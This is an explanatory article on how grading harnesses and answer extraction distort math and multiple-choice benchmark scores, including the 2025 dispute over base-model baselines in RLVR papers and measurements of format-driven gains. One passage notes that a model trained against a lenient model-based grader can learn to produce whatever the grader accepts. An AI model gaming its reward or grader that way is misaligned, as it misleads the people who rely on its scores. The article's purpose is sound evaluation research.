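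Symbolic equivalence can give undeserved credit when a question asks for an answer in a particular form. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* lists x² − 2x + 1 as a correct answer that string comparison rejected because the reference was (x − 1)². But if the question asked the model to factor x² − 2x + 1, the model could copy the expression from the question and get credit under symbolic equivalence. The same problem arises with questions that ask for a simplified fraction or root. Hendrycks and colleagues' exact matching was much stricter about notation, but it did require the reference form.

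If the reference is the interval (1, 2) and the model writes 1 < x < 2, Math-Verify rejects the answer by default. Otherwise, a model could answer "solve this inequality" by repeating the inequality. The rule also rejects correct solutions written as inequalities, so users can switch it off. Math-Verify does accept an interval when the reference is an inequality. Removing units can also let a wrong answer pass, since 10 cm and 10 m both become 10.

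Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both kinds of error. They sampled replies to problems from four math training sets and used GPT-4o to label whether each final answer matched the reference. Two people checked a sample of the labels and agreed with nearly all of them. On replies from a strong reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, three rule-based graders performed as follows:

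| Grader | Right answers credited, MATH | Right answers credited, Skywork-OR1 | Credited answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mainly string matching | 92% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | Almost 100% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 88% | 99% or more |

On Skywork-OR1, a harder and more varied collection, the rules missed correct answers such as 45° for π/4 and a written-out formula for the number of ways to choose four items from n. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which may make those models' lead look smaller than it is.

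The last column shows precision, the share of credited answers that are right. The formula for observed accuracy instead uses f, the share of wrong answers that get credit. The same precision can correspond to different values of f, depending on how many of the model's answers are right. On Skywork-OR1, Math-Verify's precision was 98.8%. If half of a model's answers are right, that precision means about 1% of the wrong ones get credit. If 90% are right, it means almost 10% of the wrong ones do, because there are so few of them.

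These rates may also not reflect the factoring problem. GPT-4o was given the question but was instructed to judge whether the two answers were equivalent. It could easily have approved an unfactored answer, in which case the symbolic grader's mistake would have counted as a correct verdict.

Model-based graders, in which a language model compares the answers, can recognize that 45° equals π/4, but they also accept more wrong answers. Huang and colleagues gave several such graders the replies that Math-Verify had rejected. A general 7-billion-parameter reasoning model found 59% of the right answers among them on average, but 21% of the answers it credited were wrong. A small model trained specifically for grading, general-verifier, found 86%, and 10% of the answers it credited were wrong. Running it after Math-Verify raised the share of right answers credited on Skywork-OR1 from 88% to 98%,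 while overall precision fell by less than a point. This combination looks better for scoring a benchmark than either grader alone.

Some model-based graders also accepted text that contained no real answer. This should rarely affect an ordinary benchmark run, because models don't normally reply that way. It matters much more when the grader supplies the reward in training, because a model can then learn to produce whatever the grader accepts.

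*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared model-based graders with human labels on about 4,000 expert-level science and math questions. When the graders received the full reply and could output at most eight tokens, two of them had similar accuracy on math, 78.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 81.6% for xVerify-8B-I, a model trained for grading. But Qwen accepted 92.0% of the right answers, while xVerify accepted only 55.8%. The right answers that xVerify rejected can't outnumber its total errors, so at most 42% of the answers were right. Qwen therefore accepted between 22% and 32% of the wrong answers.

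The same Qwen model graded strictly when its output limit was raised to 4,000 tokens. Its accuracy barely changed, at 77.9%, but it marked only 47.5% of the right answers as correct. The prompt and token limit are part of a model-based grader's own harness, and they can affect a benchmark score as much as the choice of grading model.

### When the grader finds no answer

Even a good fallback chain fails to extract an answer from some replies. Most harnesses count those replies as wrong. The alternative is to leave them out of the average, which is the same as dividing the usual score by the extraction rate.

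The difference can be large. Qian and He tested three models on 1,000 algebra problems from MATH, with 64 replies per problem and a cap of 1,024 tokens. They accepted only boxed answers and counted a missing box as wrong. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

| Model | No box | Score, missing counted wrong | Score, missing left out | Score if every missing answer were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
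| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7% | 47.0% | About 65% | 74.7% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 4.9% | 65.8% | About 69% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6% | 89.8% | About 92% | 92.4% |

Tülu-3-8B is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. It leads Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's own chat version, by 18.8 points if missing answers count as wrong, but by about 4 if the harness leaves them out. The two models' ranges of possible scores overlap, so these figures don't show which one solved more problems. Qwen2.5-7B is ahead of both however missing answers are treated.

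Leaving out the unreadable replies assumes that they are right as often as the readable ones. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) provide a way to check this in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They asked 36 models to end their replies with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, extracted it with a search pattern, and compared it with the reference using Math-Verify. A separate language model judged the full replies, and its verdicts agreed with human labels 97.5% of the time.

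On five math benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME, the pattern failed on over 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies and around 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. The failures lowered Llama's score by 29.0 points and Qwen's by 2.6. Fewer than half of the Llama replies it failed on were therefore right, compared with about one in eight of Qwen's. One likely reason for the difference is the 2,048-token cap, which would have cut off some long solutions before they reached an answer. No answer can be recovered from those replies, though one often can from a finished reply in the wrong format.

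Comparison errors lowered scores further, even with Math-Verify. They lowered Qwen-3 32B's score by 7.7 points and Gemma-3 27B's by 9.7. Gemma's score was underestimated despite its high extraction rate, since pattern failures lowered it by only 1.1 points. For Llama-3 70B, pattern failures caused nearly all of the loss, and the model ranked about 13 places lower than it did when the language model graded the answers.

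Counting unreadable replies as wrong is the safer default, because leaving them out can reward a model for not finishing. A model that reaches an answer on only 10 of 100 problems and gets 9 of them right would score 90% if the other 90 were left out, instead of 9%. But if many replies are unreadable, neither figure is a good estimate of ability, and the extraction rate has to appear next to the score.

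It is better to prevent unreadable replies. In a separate experiment, Qian and He stopped the reasoning at a set length and added "Final answer:" and the opening of a box, so the model only had to fill in the box. With 1,024 tokens for reasoning, about 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's MATH replies were unreadable, compared with 27.7% in the main test.

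## The dispute over base-model scores in reinforcement learning papers (2025)

A faulty harness is most misleading when a paper's main result is a difference between two scores. In 2025 this became a problem for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several replies to each problem, and the program gives each reply a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares each reward with the average for the same problem and makes replies with above-average rewards more likely.

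Papers on RLVR report the score after training minus the score before it. If training makes the grader credit more of the model's correct answers, the score rises even when the model is no better at math. RLVR makes this error likely because the checking program can reward only answers it can parse, so the trained model has practiced the required format, while the starting model has often had only pretraining.

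### Seven papers and their starting scores

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published the essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. It covers seven widely discussed papers, some of which reported large gains from random rewards or no external reward. For each paper, Chandak and colleagues compared the reported score of the starting model with a score from the official Qwen releases or from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, in which Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues evaluated many models with one harness. Most of the papers reported a much lower score for the starting model than these sources did. In quite a few cases, even the trained model's reported score was lower than the score these sources gave for the untrained model.

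Chandak and colleagues inferred likely causes from the settings each paper described, and didn't run any models themselves. The likely causes they identified were answer formats, weak parsing, unsuitable temperatures, low output caps and missing few-shot examples, all of which can be changed without training the model.

The official Qwen figures come from few-shot prompting, but some of the trained models they were compared with were given no examples. Chandak and colleagues conceded that this wasn't fully fair, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding a few examples to the prompt. The comparison is a sensible test of whether the training is worth doing, but a poor measure of what the training changed, because the prompts also differ.

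### Spurious Rewards and the 15-point gap

The best-known of the seven papers is *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with math-heavy pretraining and no chat training, and replaced the usual reward with weaker and weaker substitutes. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model, or about 75 more correct answers out of 500.

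The table uses the gains that Chandak and colleagues quoted in May. The last two columns follow by arithmetic:

| A reply earns the reward if | Reported gain | Score after training | Points above 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 28.8 | 78.2% | 13.9 |
| It matches the untrained model's most common answer | 26.5 | 75.9% | 11.6 |
| It matches a common answer that is wrong | 24.6 | 74.0% | 9.7 |
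| A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 70.8% | 6.5 |
| It contains a box with anything in it | 16.4 | 65.8% | 1.5 |

Measured against the higher baseline, the gain from the true reward shrinks to just under half its original size, and the gain from the random reward shrinks to less than a third. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box produces almost no gain.

These remaining differences also depend on when training stops. In the June version of the paper, the random-reward model scores 65.0% after 150 training steps, level with the higher baseline, and the box-reward model scores 71.4%. After 300 steps, the box-reward model scores 63.2%.

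More seriously, the subtraction takes the "before" score from one harness and the "after" score from another. In the discussion below the essay, a reader objected that the evidence was equally consistent with a better harness adding 15 points to every model, trained or not. The trained model would then score about 93%, and the whole 28.8-point gain would remain. A score that high is unlikely, since Qwen's own chat version of the model, which had far more training, scored only 82.9% in *A Sober Look*. At the other extreme, RLVR may already have taught the model everything the better harness makes up for. The trained model would then stay at 78.2%, and the subtraction would be right. If training had made the model dependent on one prompt, a different harness could even lower its score.

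The essay's writers agreed that re-evaluating every model with one reliable harness would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had released no trained checkpoints to test. They pointed to two other RL papers that reported scores of 63.6% and 64.8% for the same starting model. They also narrowed their main claim, saying that if better inference settings can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether RL is improving reasoning. The reader concluded that the criticized papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

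This is the fairest reading of the essay. In a review of *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research similarly noted that the higher baseline doesn't account for the entire gain.

### Where the 49% came from

The low baseline wasn't a miscalculation. Two months before the essay, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had tested the same model with Qwen's official template and got 50.6%, a difference of six problems. They also tried other prompts, with greedy decoding and a cap of 3,000 tokens. These are the MATH-500 scores:

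| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template, which asks for reasoning and answer inside tags | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template, which asks for a boxed answer | 33.0% | 50.6% |
| Four worked examples | 50.4% | 61.6% |
| The question alone | 61.8% | 69.0% |

Both models scored highest when they were sent only the question, with no template or worked examples. Removing the Qwen template raised the larger model's score by 18.4 points, or 92 problems. Worked examples, which can teach a model the answer format, helped less.

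Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions followed directly by their answers. A bare question would then resemble the training data, while a template would add unfamiliar text. In support of this, the Qwen2.5 models answered every bare question instead of continuing it as a document. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which also had no chat training, answered least often of the models tested, so testing without a template would not be a fair default for all models.

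A mismatched template can suppress a model's math ability, and RL can then restore it. The gain is real for someone who has to use the template, but anyone else can get much of it by removing the template. The random-reward model in *Spurious Rewards* scores only 1.8 points above 69.0%, though this comparison also mixes harnesses.

The table doesn't show why the R1 template led to a score of zero. The model may have stopped solving the problems, or it may have put its answers outside the part of the output that the grader checked.

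### The reply from the Spurious Rewards team

In June, Shao and colleagues added a test of five prompts to their paper, including the one from *A Sober Look*. They also gave the share of replies with an answer the harness could parse. Dividing accuracy by that share gives the last column, on the assumption that an unreadable reply never scores:

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 accuracy | Readable replies | Accuracy among readable replies |
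|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
| *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, another RL paper | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

Shao and colleagues took this as a sign that format explains little of the variation, which seems right for some prompts. The filler text raised accuracy by 19.4 points over the default, but it raised the share of readable replies by only 5.2 points. The "Math Problem:" prompt raised accuracy even though fewer replies were readable.

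By contrast, the prompt from *A Sober Look* raised the share of readable replies by 14.2 points and accuracy by 12.2 points, while accuracy among readable replies barely changed. One would expect this if the prompt mainly helped the model put its answer in the right place or finish its reply. This comparison is the closest to the disputed one, so format could explain much of the gap between 49.4% and 64.3%.

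The Spurious Rewards team wrote in a follow-up post that this sensitivity to prompts makes baselines harder to compare across papers. For example, the filler text raised scores, although other randomly chosen text didn't always help.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the training with each prompt. The runs with the default, "Math Problem:" and SimpleRL-Zoo prompts ended at similar scores, even though their starting scores ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. This supports the critics' view that a better starting prompt leaves less to gain from training, and is evidence against a better setup adding the same number of points before and after training. But each run used its own prompt for both training and evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show how one trained model would score under several prompts. It also provides little evidence about the grader.

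Shao and colleagues kept their original baseline. In the abstract of the February 2026 version, they still report gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from true rewards, but they now say, as their critics do, that gains from random rewards need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

### How a random reward can raise a score

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the model writing code more often when it solves problems. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's replies on MATH-500 contained Python code, whose output the model had to predict because nothing ran it. These replies were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, more than 90% of replies contained code.

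GRPO can reinforce behavior that is already common in a model, even without useful rewards, because it clips each update to limit how far a token's probability can move in proportion to its current value. With a 20% limit, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4% before clipping applies, while a token at 85% would have to reach 102%, so clipping never limits its rise. Training on random rewards therefore tends to favor choices that the model already makes often. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain.

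They also made the untrained model begin each reply with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, which could have arisen because the model used code mainly on easier problems. It also shows that a prompt can close the 15-point gap by changing how the model solves problems, not only by making its answers easier to find.

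Even the reward for boxes may have raised scores partly by encouraging the model to write code. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only replies that had a box and no Python, the gain disappeared. If the original gain had come only from boxes, some of it should have remained. But the new reward also discouraged the useful habit of writing Python, and that loss could have hidden a gain from better formatting.

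Most models from other families didn't benefit from random rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that training with random rewards can raise or lower reasoning scores considerably, so the 21.4-point gain from one experiment is not a reliable estimate of the usual effect.

### Training on format alone as a control

Another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reported an even larger jump. Training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. The paper's October 2025 version compares this result with that of a model rewarded whenever the harness could parse its final answer, right or wrong.

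By their account, 8.6 of the 37.6 points went beyond format correction, so the other 29.0 points, about three quarters of the gain, could be obtained without rewarding correct answers. The average gain over six math benchmarks was 18.1 points, of which 7.0 went beyond format correction.

This control is much more informative than subtracting someone else's baseline, because Wang and colleagues used the same starting model and evaluation throughout. But "format correction" includes more than putting an answer in a box. In one printed example, the untrained model repeats the word "Highlight" and never gives an answer, so no extractor could recover a right one. Rewarding readable answers trains the model to avoid such loops, and may also encourage useful habits such as writing code. The 29.0 points are therefore an upper estimate of what a better extractor could have recovered.

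*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which trains a model to be more certain of its own replies, faced a similar charge. According to *Do Recent LLM-RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary of the essay by Baobao Algorithm Notes, the untrained model scored poorly because it didn't follow GSM8K's original answer format. With boxed answers, it reportedly beat the trained model. To test whether its gains come only from formatting, the paper compares its confidence reward with a format-only reward. The confidence reward generally did better, though the paper accepts that it would have no advantage on a benchmark so easy that format was the only obstacle.

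The two effects may also occur at different times. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained with a format-only reward improved about as much as one trained with a correctness reward for the first 15 training steps, and the paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in that phase to format. The format-only model then stopped improving, while the other continued. Gains reported from only a short training run may therefore come mostly from format.

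### Gains that survived under one harness

Hochlehnert and colleagues avoided the mixed-harness problem by evaluating models before and after RL with the same software. Their survey of 21 published models shows why this was necessary. The developers had used at least seven named evaluation programs as well as their own code, and the settings for AIME 2024 varied widely:

| Model | Evaluation program | Temperature | Output cap in tokens | Runs averaged |
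|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-7B | Custom | 0 | 3,000 | 1 |
| LIMR | Custom | 0.4 | 3,072 | 4 |
| OpenThinker-32B | Evalchemy | 0.7 | 32,768 | 5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Verl | 0.6 | 32,768 | 16 |
| Open-RS1 | LightEval | 0.6 | 32,768 | 32 |

For the new evaluation, they used LightEval with a grader similar to Math-Verify, tuned the sampling settings for each model, and chose suitable templates. They averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC, a 40-problem competition set, and three on the larger benchmarks. Some of the results were:

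| Starting model | Model after RL | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.3% → 76.9% | 8.7% → 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 64.3% → 76.5% | 8.7% → 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 64.3% → 79.4% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6% → 83.9% | 0.0% → 15.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9% → 87.8% | 22.3% → 30.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 84.9% → 84.2% | 22.3% → 24.7% |

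The three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained between 12.2 and 15.1 points on MATH-500, or at least 61 problems each. The subtraction for *Spurious Rewards*, though unsafe, left a gain of 13.9 points for the true reward. This falls within the same range, so the result is plausible, at least for true rewards. *A Sober Look* calls the improvements from RL modest in its abstract, which seems too harsh for these results.

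The gains mostly disappeared when the starting model was already good at the task. R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned from the worked reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and of the RL models built on it, only DeepScaleR improved clearly across benchmarks. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement.

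Papers can also overstate a gain by reporting too high a score for the trained model. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaged 32 runs per model on AIME 2024. Open-RS3 scored 30.9%, against a published 46.7%, and DeepScaleR scored 38.5%, against 43.1%. DAPO-Qwen-32B, however, scored slightly higher than its developers had reported.

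Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B do poorly on AIME 2025, which suggests that memorization could also explain their gains on MATH-500. When Tu and colleagues gave the base model only the first 80% of each problem's text, it still reached the right final answer on 58.0% of MATH-500 but on none of AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model. The model had probably seen many MATH-500 problems in pretraining. Reinforcement learning could then raise the score by making remembered answers easier to retrieve, and changing the harness wouldn't reveal this.

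### Separating grading from sampling

Of the disputed settings, only the grader's effect is measurable by re-scoring, because the others change the replies themselves.

| What changes | Does the model write new replies? | Reported size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Yes | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024 |
| Temperature | Yes | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | Yes | Up to 8 points |
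| Hardware | Yes | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Prompt, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 19.4 points on MATH-500 between the five prompts Shao and colleagues tested |
| Extractor or comparison rule | No | Not measured for the disputed baseline |

The first four figures come from Hochlehnert and colleagues. They report that scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, measured over 20 runs of nine models. The upper end is too large to be a standard deviation on AIME. If a model's results on the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and none of the AIME standard deviations in the paper's main results is above 8.9. The 15 points are more likely the spread between runs. Even so, a model can easily gain two or three problems by luck in a single AIME run.

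Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks to reduce the noise from random seeds. But this noise can't explain the 15-point gap on MATH-500, where the standard deviation for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was only 0.5.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation programs, LightEval and Evalchemy, using the same decoding settings. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 with both, while S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Averaged over three seeds, that gap is little more than one problem, so chance could explain it. The programs can also differ in their prompts and in the software that runs the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

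Prompt format had a clearer effect, but its direction depended on the model. Chat models did best with a math prompt inside their own template, while the Qwen2.5-Math models in Liu and colleagues' tests did best with the question alone. Giving every model the same prompt therefore does not ensure a fair comparison.

The harness found no answer in 21.1% of the replies behind the disputed 49.4% score. A better extractor could leave the score at 49.4%, if all of those replies were wrong, or raise it to as much as 70.5%, if all were right. The higher baseline of 64.3% is within this range, so grading alone could explain anywhere from none to all of the gap between the two baselines. Reading the stored replies would narrow the range, and re-scoring the trained model's replies in the same way would show how much of the gain from training remained. Lyu made this kind of comparison in 2026 with released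 checkpoints.

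## Measuring how much of a training gain is answer format (2026)

Re-scoring a model's stored replies from before and after training can show whether its answers improved or only became easier for the scorer to find. Lyu generated such replies from publicly released models to test the claim that training on math with RLVR teaches a model something useful beyond math. Developers often report that scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU also rose after this training, and treat the rise as a sign of such transfer. Those benchmarks are multiple choice, so Lyu's main result is about choosing a letter rather than working out a number or writing code.

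Each test compares a base model, which has only been pretrained, with a model produced by applying RL directly to it. Both answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, with greedy decoding and a cap of 2,048 tokens. Lyu graded the stored replies with extractors copied from public repositories, then again with a new extractor.

### Splitting the gain

The two gradings give four quantities:

- The reported gain is the RL model's accuracy minus the base model's, with a copied extractor reading both.
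- The fixed-extractor gain is the same difference with the new extractor reading both. Lyu calls this extractor "fixed" because it stays the same in every comparison.
- The format gain is the reported gain minus the fixed-extractor gain.
- The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain.

The fixed extractor accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after the word "option" or "choice". If it finds none of these, it counts the question as wrong.

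The opening question about a runner's speed comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With an extractor that reads only boxed answers, RL appeared to raise Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 500 of these questions by 30.6 points, or 153 questions. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same replies was 9.8 points, or 49 questions. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 20.8/30.6, or 68%.

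Even the 9.8 points are probably too many. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's replies but in only 7 of the RL model's. Many of the 56 wrote out the chosen option on its own line, as in "B) The dog becomes ill, and the tapeworm benefits," a form that the fixed extractor doesn't accept. An extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math repository found the correct letter in 43 of them. These are the gains that each extractor reports on the same replies:

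| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | Box, then stated answers | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then other phrases and letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

If the true gain is 1.0 point, the format share is about 97% rather than 68%. The last extractor shows a loss because RL training had shifted the model's answers into boxes. That extractor was written for a prompt that requests an "Answer:" line, and Lyu's prompts didn't request one.

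Such disagreements were common. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured with the copied extractors differed by a median of 15.1 points. Without the simple-evals extractors, the median was still 9.6 points.

### The result for four 7B pairs

The main result covers MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, using four model pairs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B (two pairs), Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. All four RL models come from one research group's SimpleRL releases. The average gain was 22.5 points with the copied extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. Dividing the total format gain by the total reported gain gives a format share of 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

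A box-only extractor misses more of the base models' answers because those models box their answers less often. Among the multiple-choice replies where the fixed extractor found an answer, Lyu found a box in only 26.6% of the base models' replies, compared with 58.3% of the RL models'. Nearly all the other base-model answers were in ordinary sentences.

When the prompt told both models to put the letter in a box, the format share fell only from 86% to 79%. The RL models still followed the instruction more often.

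Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so it needs an independent check. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read 2,720 of the replies without seeing the answer key or which model had produced the text, and Claude Opus 5.5 resolved the cases where they differed. When the fixed extractor found a letter, the resulting answers matched it 98.6% of the time. The Claude models also found answers that the extractor had missed, and these were correct more often for the RL models. The format share based on the Claude readings is 77%, but the sample is too small to tell whether this differs from 82%. No person has checked the replies.

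Two choices push the figure up. Lyu pooled only the 46 comparisons in which a copied extractor reported a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' replies. Each comparison is one combination of model pair, benchmark, prompt and copied extractor. This selection suits the question of what a reported gain consists of, but it favors cases where the copied extractor scored the base model too low. Including every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain, even a negative one, lowers the share to 75%.

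The choice of extractors matters more. The two that read only boxes account for 89% of the total reported gain, and their format shares are 85% and 83%. The Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which can also find letters in the text, has a share of 56%. Lyu applied the box-only extractors, which were written for math, to these multiple-choice benchmarks. The 82% format share is therefore a good estimate for reusing a math extractor on multiple-choice questions, but it is probably too high for a harness designed to read letters.

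### Little format gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K

Lyu got a very different result with the same models on math problems with free-form answers. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the readable replies contained a box, both before and after RL. Where the box-only extractors showed a clear gain, the average gain was 9.7 points with those extractors and 9.6 with the fixed one.

Looser extractors made the math gains look smaller. Lyu scored both benchmarks with a rule from the training library verl, written for GSM8K, that takes the last number in the reply. Where this rule showed a clear gain, the gain averaged 7.3 points, compared with 9.9 points when the fixed extractor was used on the same replies. A format gain can therefore be negative when an extractor hides part of a real improvement.

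These results show that RL can raise math scores substantially even when box placement contributes nothing to the gain. They don't settle the 2025 dispute over starting scores, because Lyu didn't re-score the replies from *Spurious Rewards* or the other disputed papers.

### Where the 82% fails to hold

The largest exception is Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO, a model that another group trained from it with RL. Before generating any replies, Lyu said that a format share below 40% on this pair would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%.

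When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the 32B base model used a box in 99.2% of its multiple-choice replies. The measured gains from RL were similar with both extractors, at 6.4 points with the box-only extractor and 5.8 with the fixed one. This is good evidence that RL can gain little from formatting when the base model already follows the format.

The agreement under the other prompt means much less, although that prompt carries 86% of the weight in the 2.1% figure. That prompt doesn't ask for a boxed answer, so the MATH extractor could extract answers from at most 3% of the base model's replies and 12% to 19% of DAPO's. Its measured gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points came from the few answers that DAPO boxed anyway. The fixed extractor could extract answers from most of both models' replies, and its measured gains were 10.4 to 12.8 points. Because these similar gains came from different answers,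 a format share near zero doesn't prove that the copied extractor worked well.

The pair also differs from the others in its training method and developer, so model size may not explain the exception. Lyu also tested a 24-billion-parameter Mistral pair, but only three of its comparisons qualified, below the minimum of five Lyu had set in advance.

Prompt wording can change the share just as much. In an early pilot, Lyu replaced the default system message of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a new request for a boxed letter. The gain on MMLU was 18.0 points with the box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor, a format share of 31%. For the same pair and benchmark, the share was 88% and 86% under the two main prompts.

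Most of those 12.4 points came from the RL model stating an answer more often. The fixed extractor found no answer in 45.2% of the base model's replies and 24.2% of the RL model's. Among replies where it found an answer, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% for the base model and 56.7% for the RL model. Because the extractor counts a missing answer as wrong, answering more often raises measured accuracy, and none of that increase counts as a format gain.

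The fixed extractor can also fail badly on an unfamiliar style. In a pilot with 100 questions and a pair built on Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy it measured was 19 points lower after RL. RL had moved many answers to places the extractor didn't search. It could read 90% of the base model's ARC-Challenge replies but only 68% of the RL model's, and on MMLU the figure fell from 70% to 38%. Among the readable replies, the RL model was slightly more accurate. Lyu's rule about readable replies excludes this pair from the 82%.

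The choice between two reasonable extractors can change whether RL appears to help. Lyu replaced the fixed extractor with the Qwen2.5-Math one and got a similar pooled share on the same 18 comparisons, 83% instead of 86%. But in five of the 18, scores rose after RL with one extractor and fell with the other. The pooled result is more trustworthy than the split for any single model.

### What this implies for published gains

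Lyu didn't divide any published gain into format and answers. The SimpleRL-Zoo developers had reported MMLU scores for the same models, using their own prompt, random sampling and a script based on Qwen2.5-Math's code. The table compares their gains with three readings of Lyu's replies, under the prompt that requested a box:

| Base model | Published gain on MMLU | Fixed extractor | Box only | Qwen2.5-Math extractor |
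|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +18.6 | +3.8 | +31.8 | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +8.4 | +5.8 | +28.4 | −0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +6.6 | +1.0 | −2.8 | −4.6 |

None of the extractors reproduces the published column, so subtracting the fixed-extractor gains from that column would repeat the mistake of mixing two harnesses. Reducing each published figure by 82% would be equally wrong.

Format gains are at least possible in most published results of this kind. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases of reasoning models, of which 13 reported multiple-choice scores outside the training domain. Some used two scoring methods, so there were 17 sets of results. Answers were extracted from generated text in 13 of the 17 sets. One set came from comparing the probabilities of the options, which needs no extraction, and the method was unclear for the other three. Lyu didn't choose the releases by a stated rule,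 so these proportions may not hold more widely.

### Math runs that reward an unfamiliar format

Other 2026 experiments found large gains from answer format on math itself. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained small chat models with GRPO on GSM8K problems, rewarding correct answers written after four hash marks. They graded the replies to all 1,319 test problems with a strict rule that required the hash marks and a lenient rule that took the last number if the marks were missing.

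Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 11.1% to 75.4% under the strict rule, a gain of 848 problems, but gained only 61 problems under the lenient rule. By Lyu's measure, answer format accounts for the difference, which is 92.8% of the strict gain. For SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small model from another family, format accounted for 83.5%.

The Qwen model's large gain came from the unfamiliar hash marks, not from math RL in general. When Chang and colleagues asked for and rewarded boxed answers instead, the model gained only 6.9 points, because it already knew that format. SmolLM2 initially did badly with both formats and gained about 30 points with either. In another test, they rewarded correct answers without requiring the hash marks, and the Qwen model's average strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3.

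People also labeled 625 replies from three experiments without knowing which model had written them. By these labels, the strict rule overstated the small Qwen model's gain by at least 34 points. The labels couldn't show whether the answers themselves had improved, because the interval for that gain ran from −27 to +30 points. The lenient rule's estimate of a 4.6-point gain is more precise, but it depends on the last number in each reply being the model's answer.

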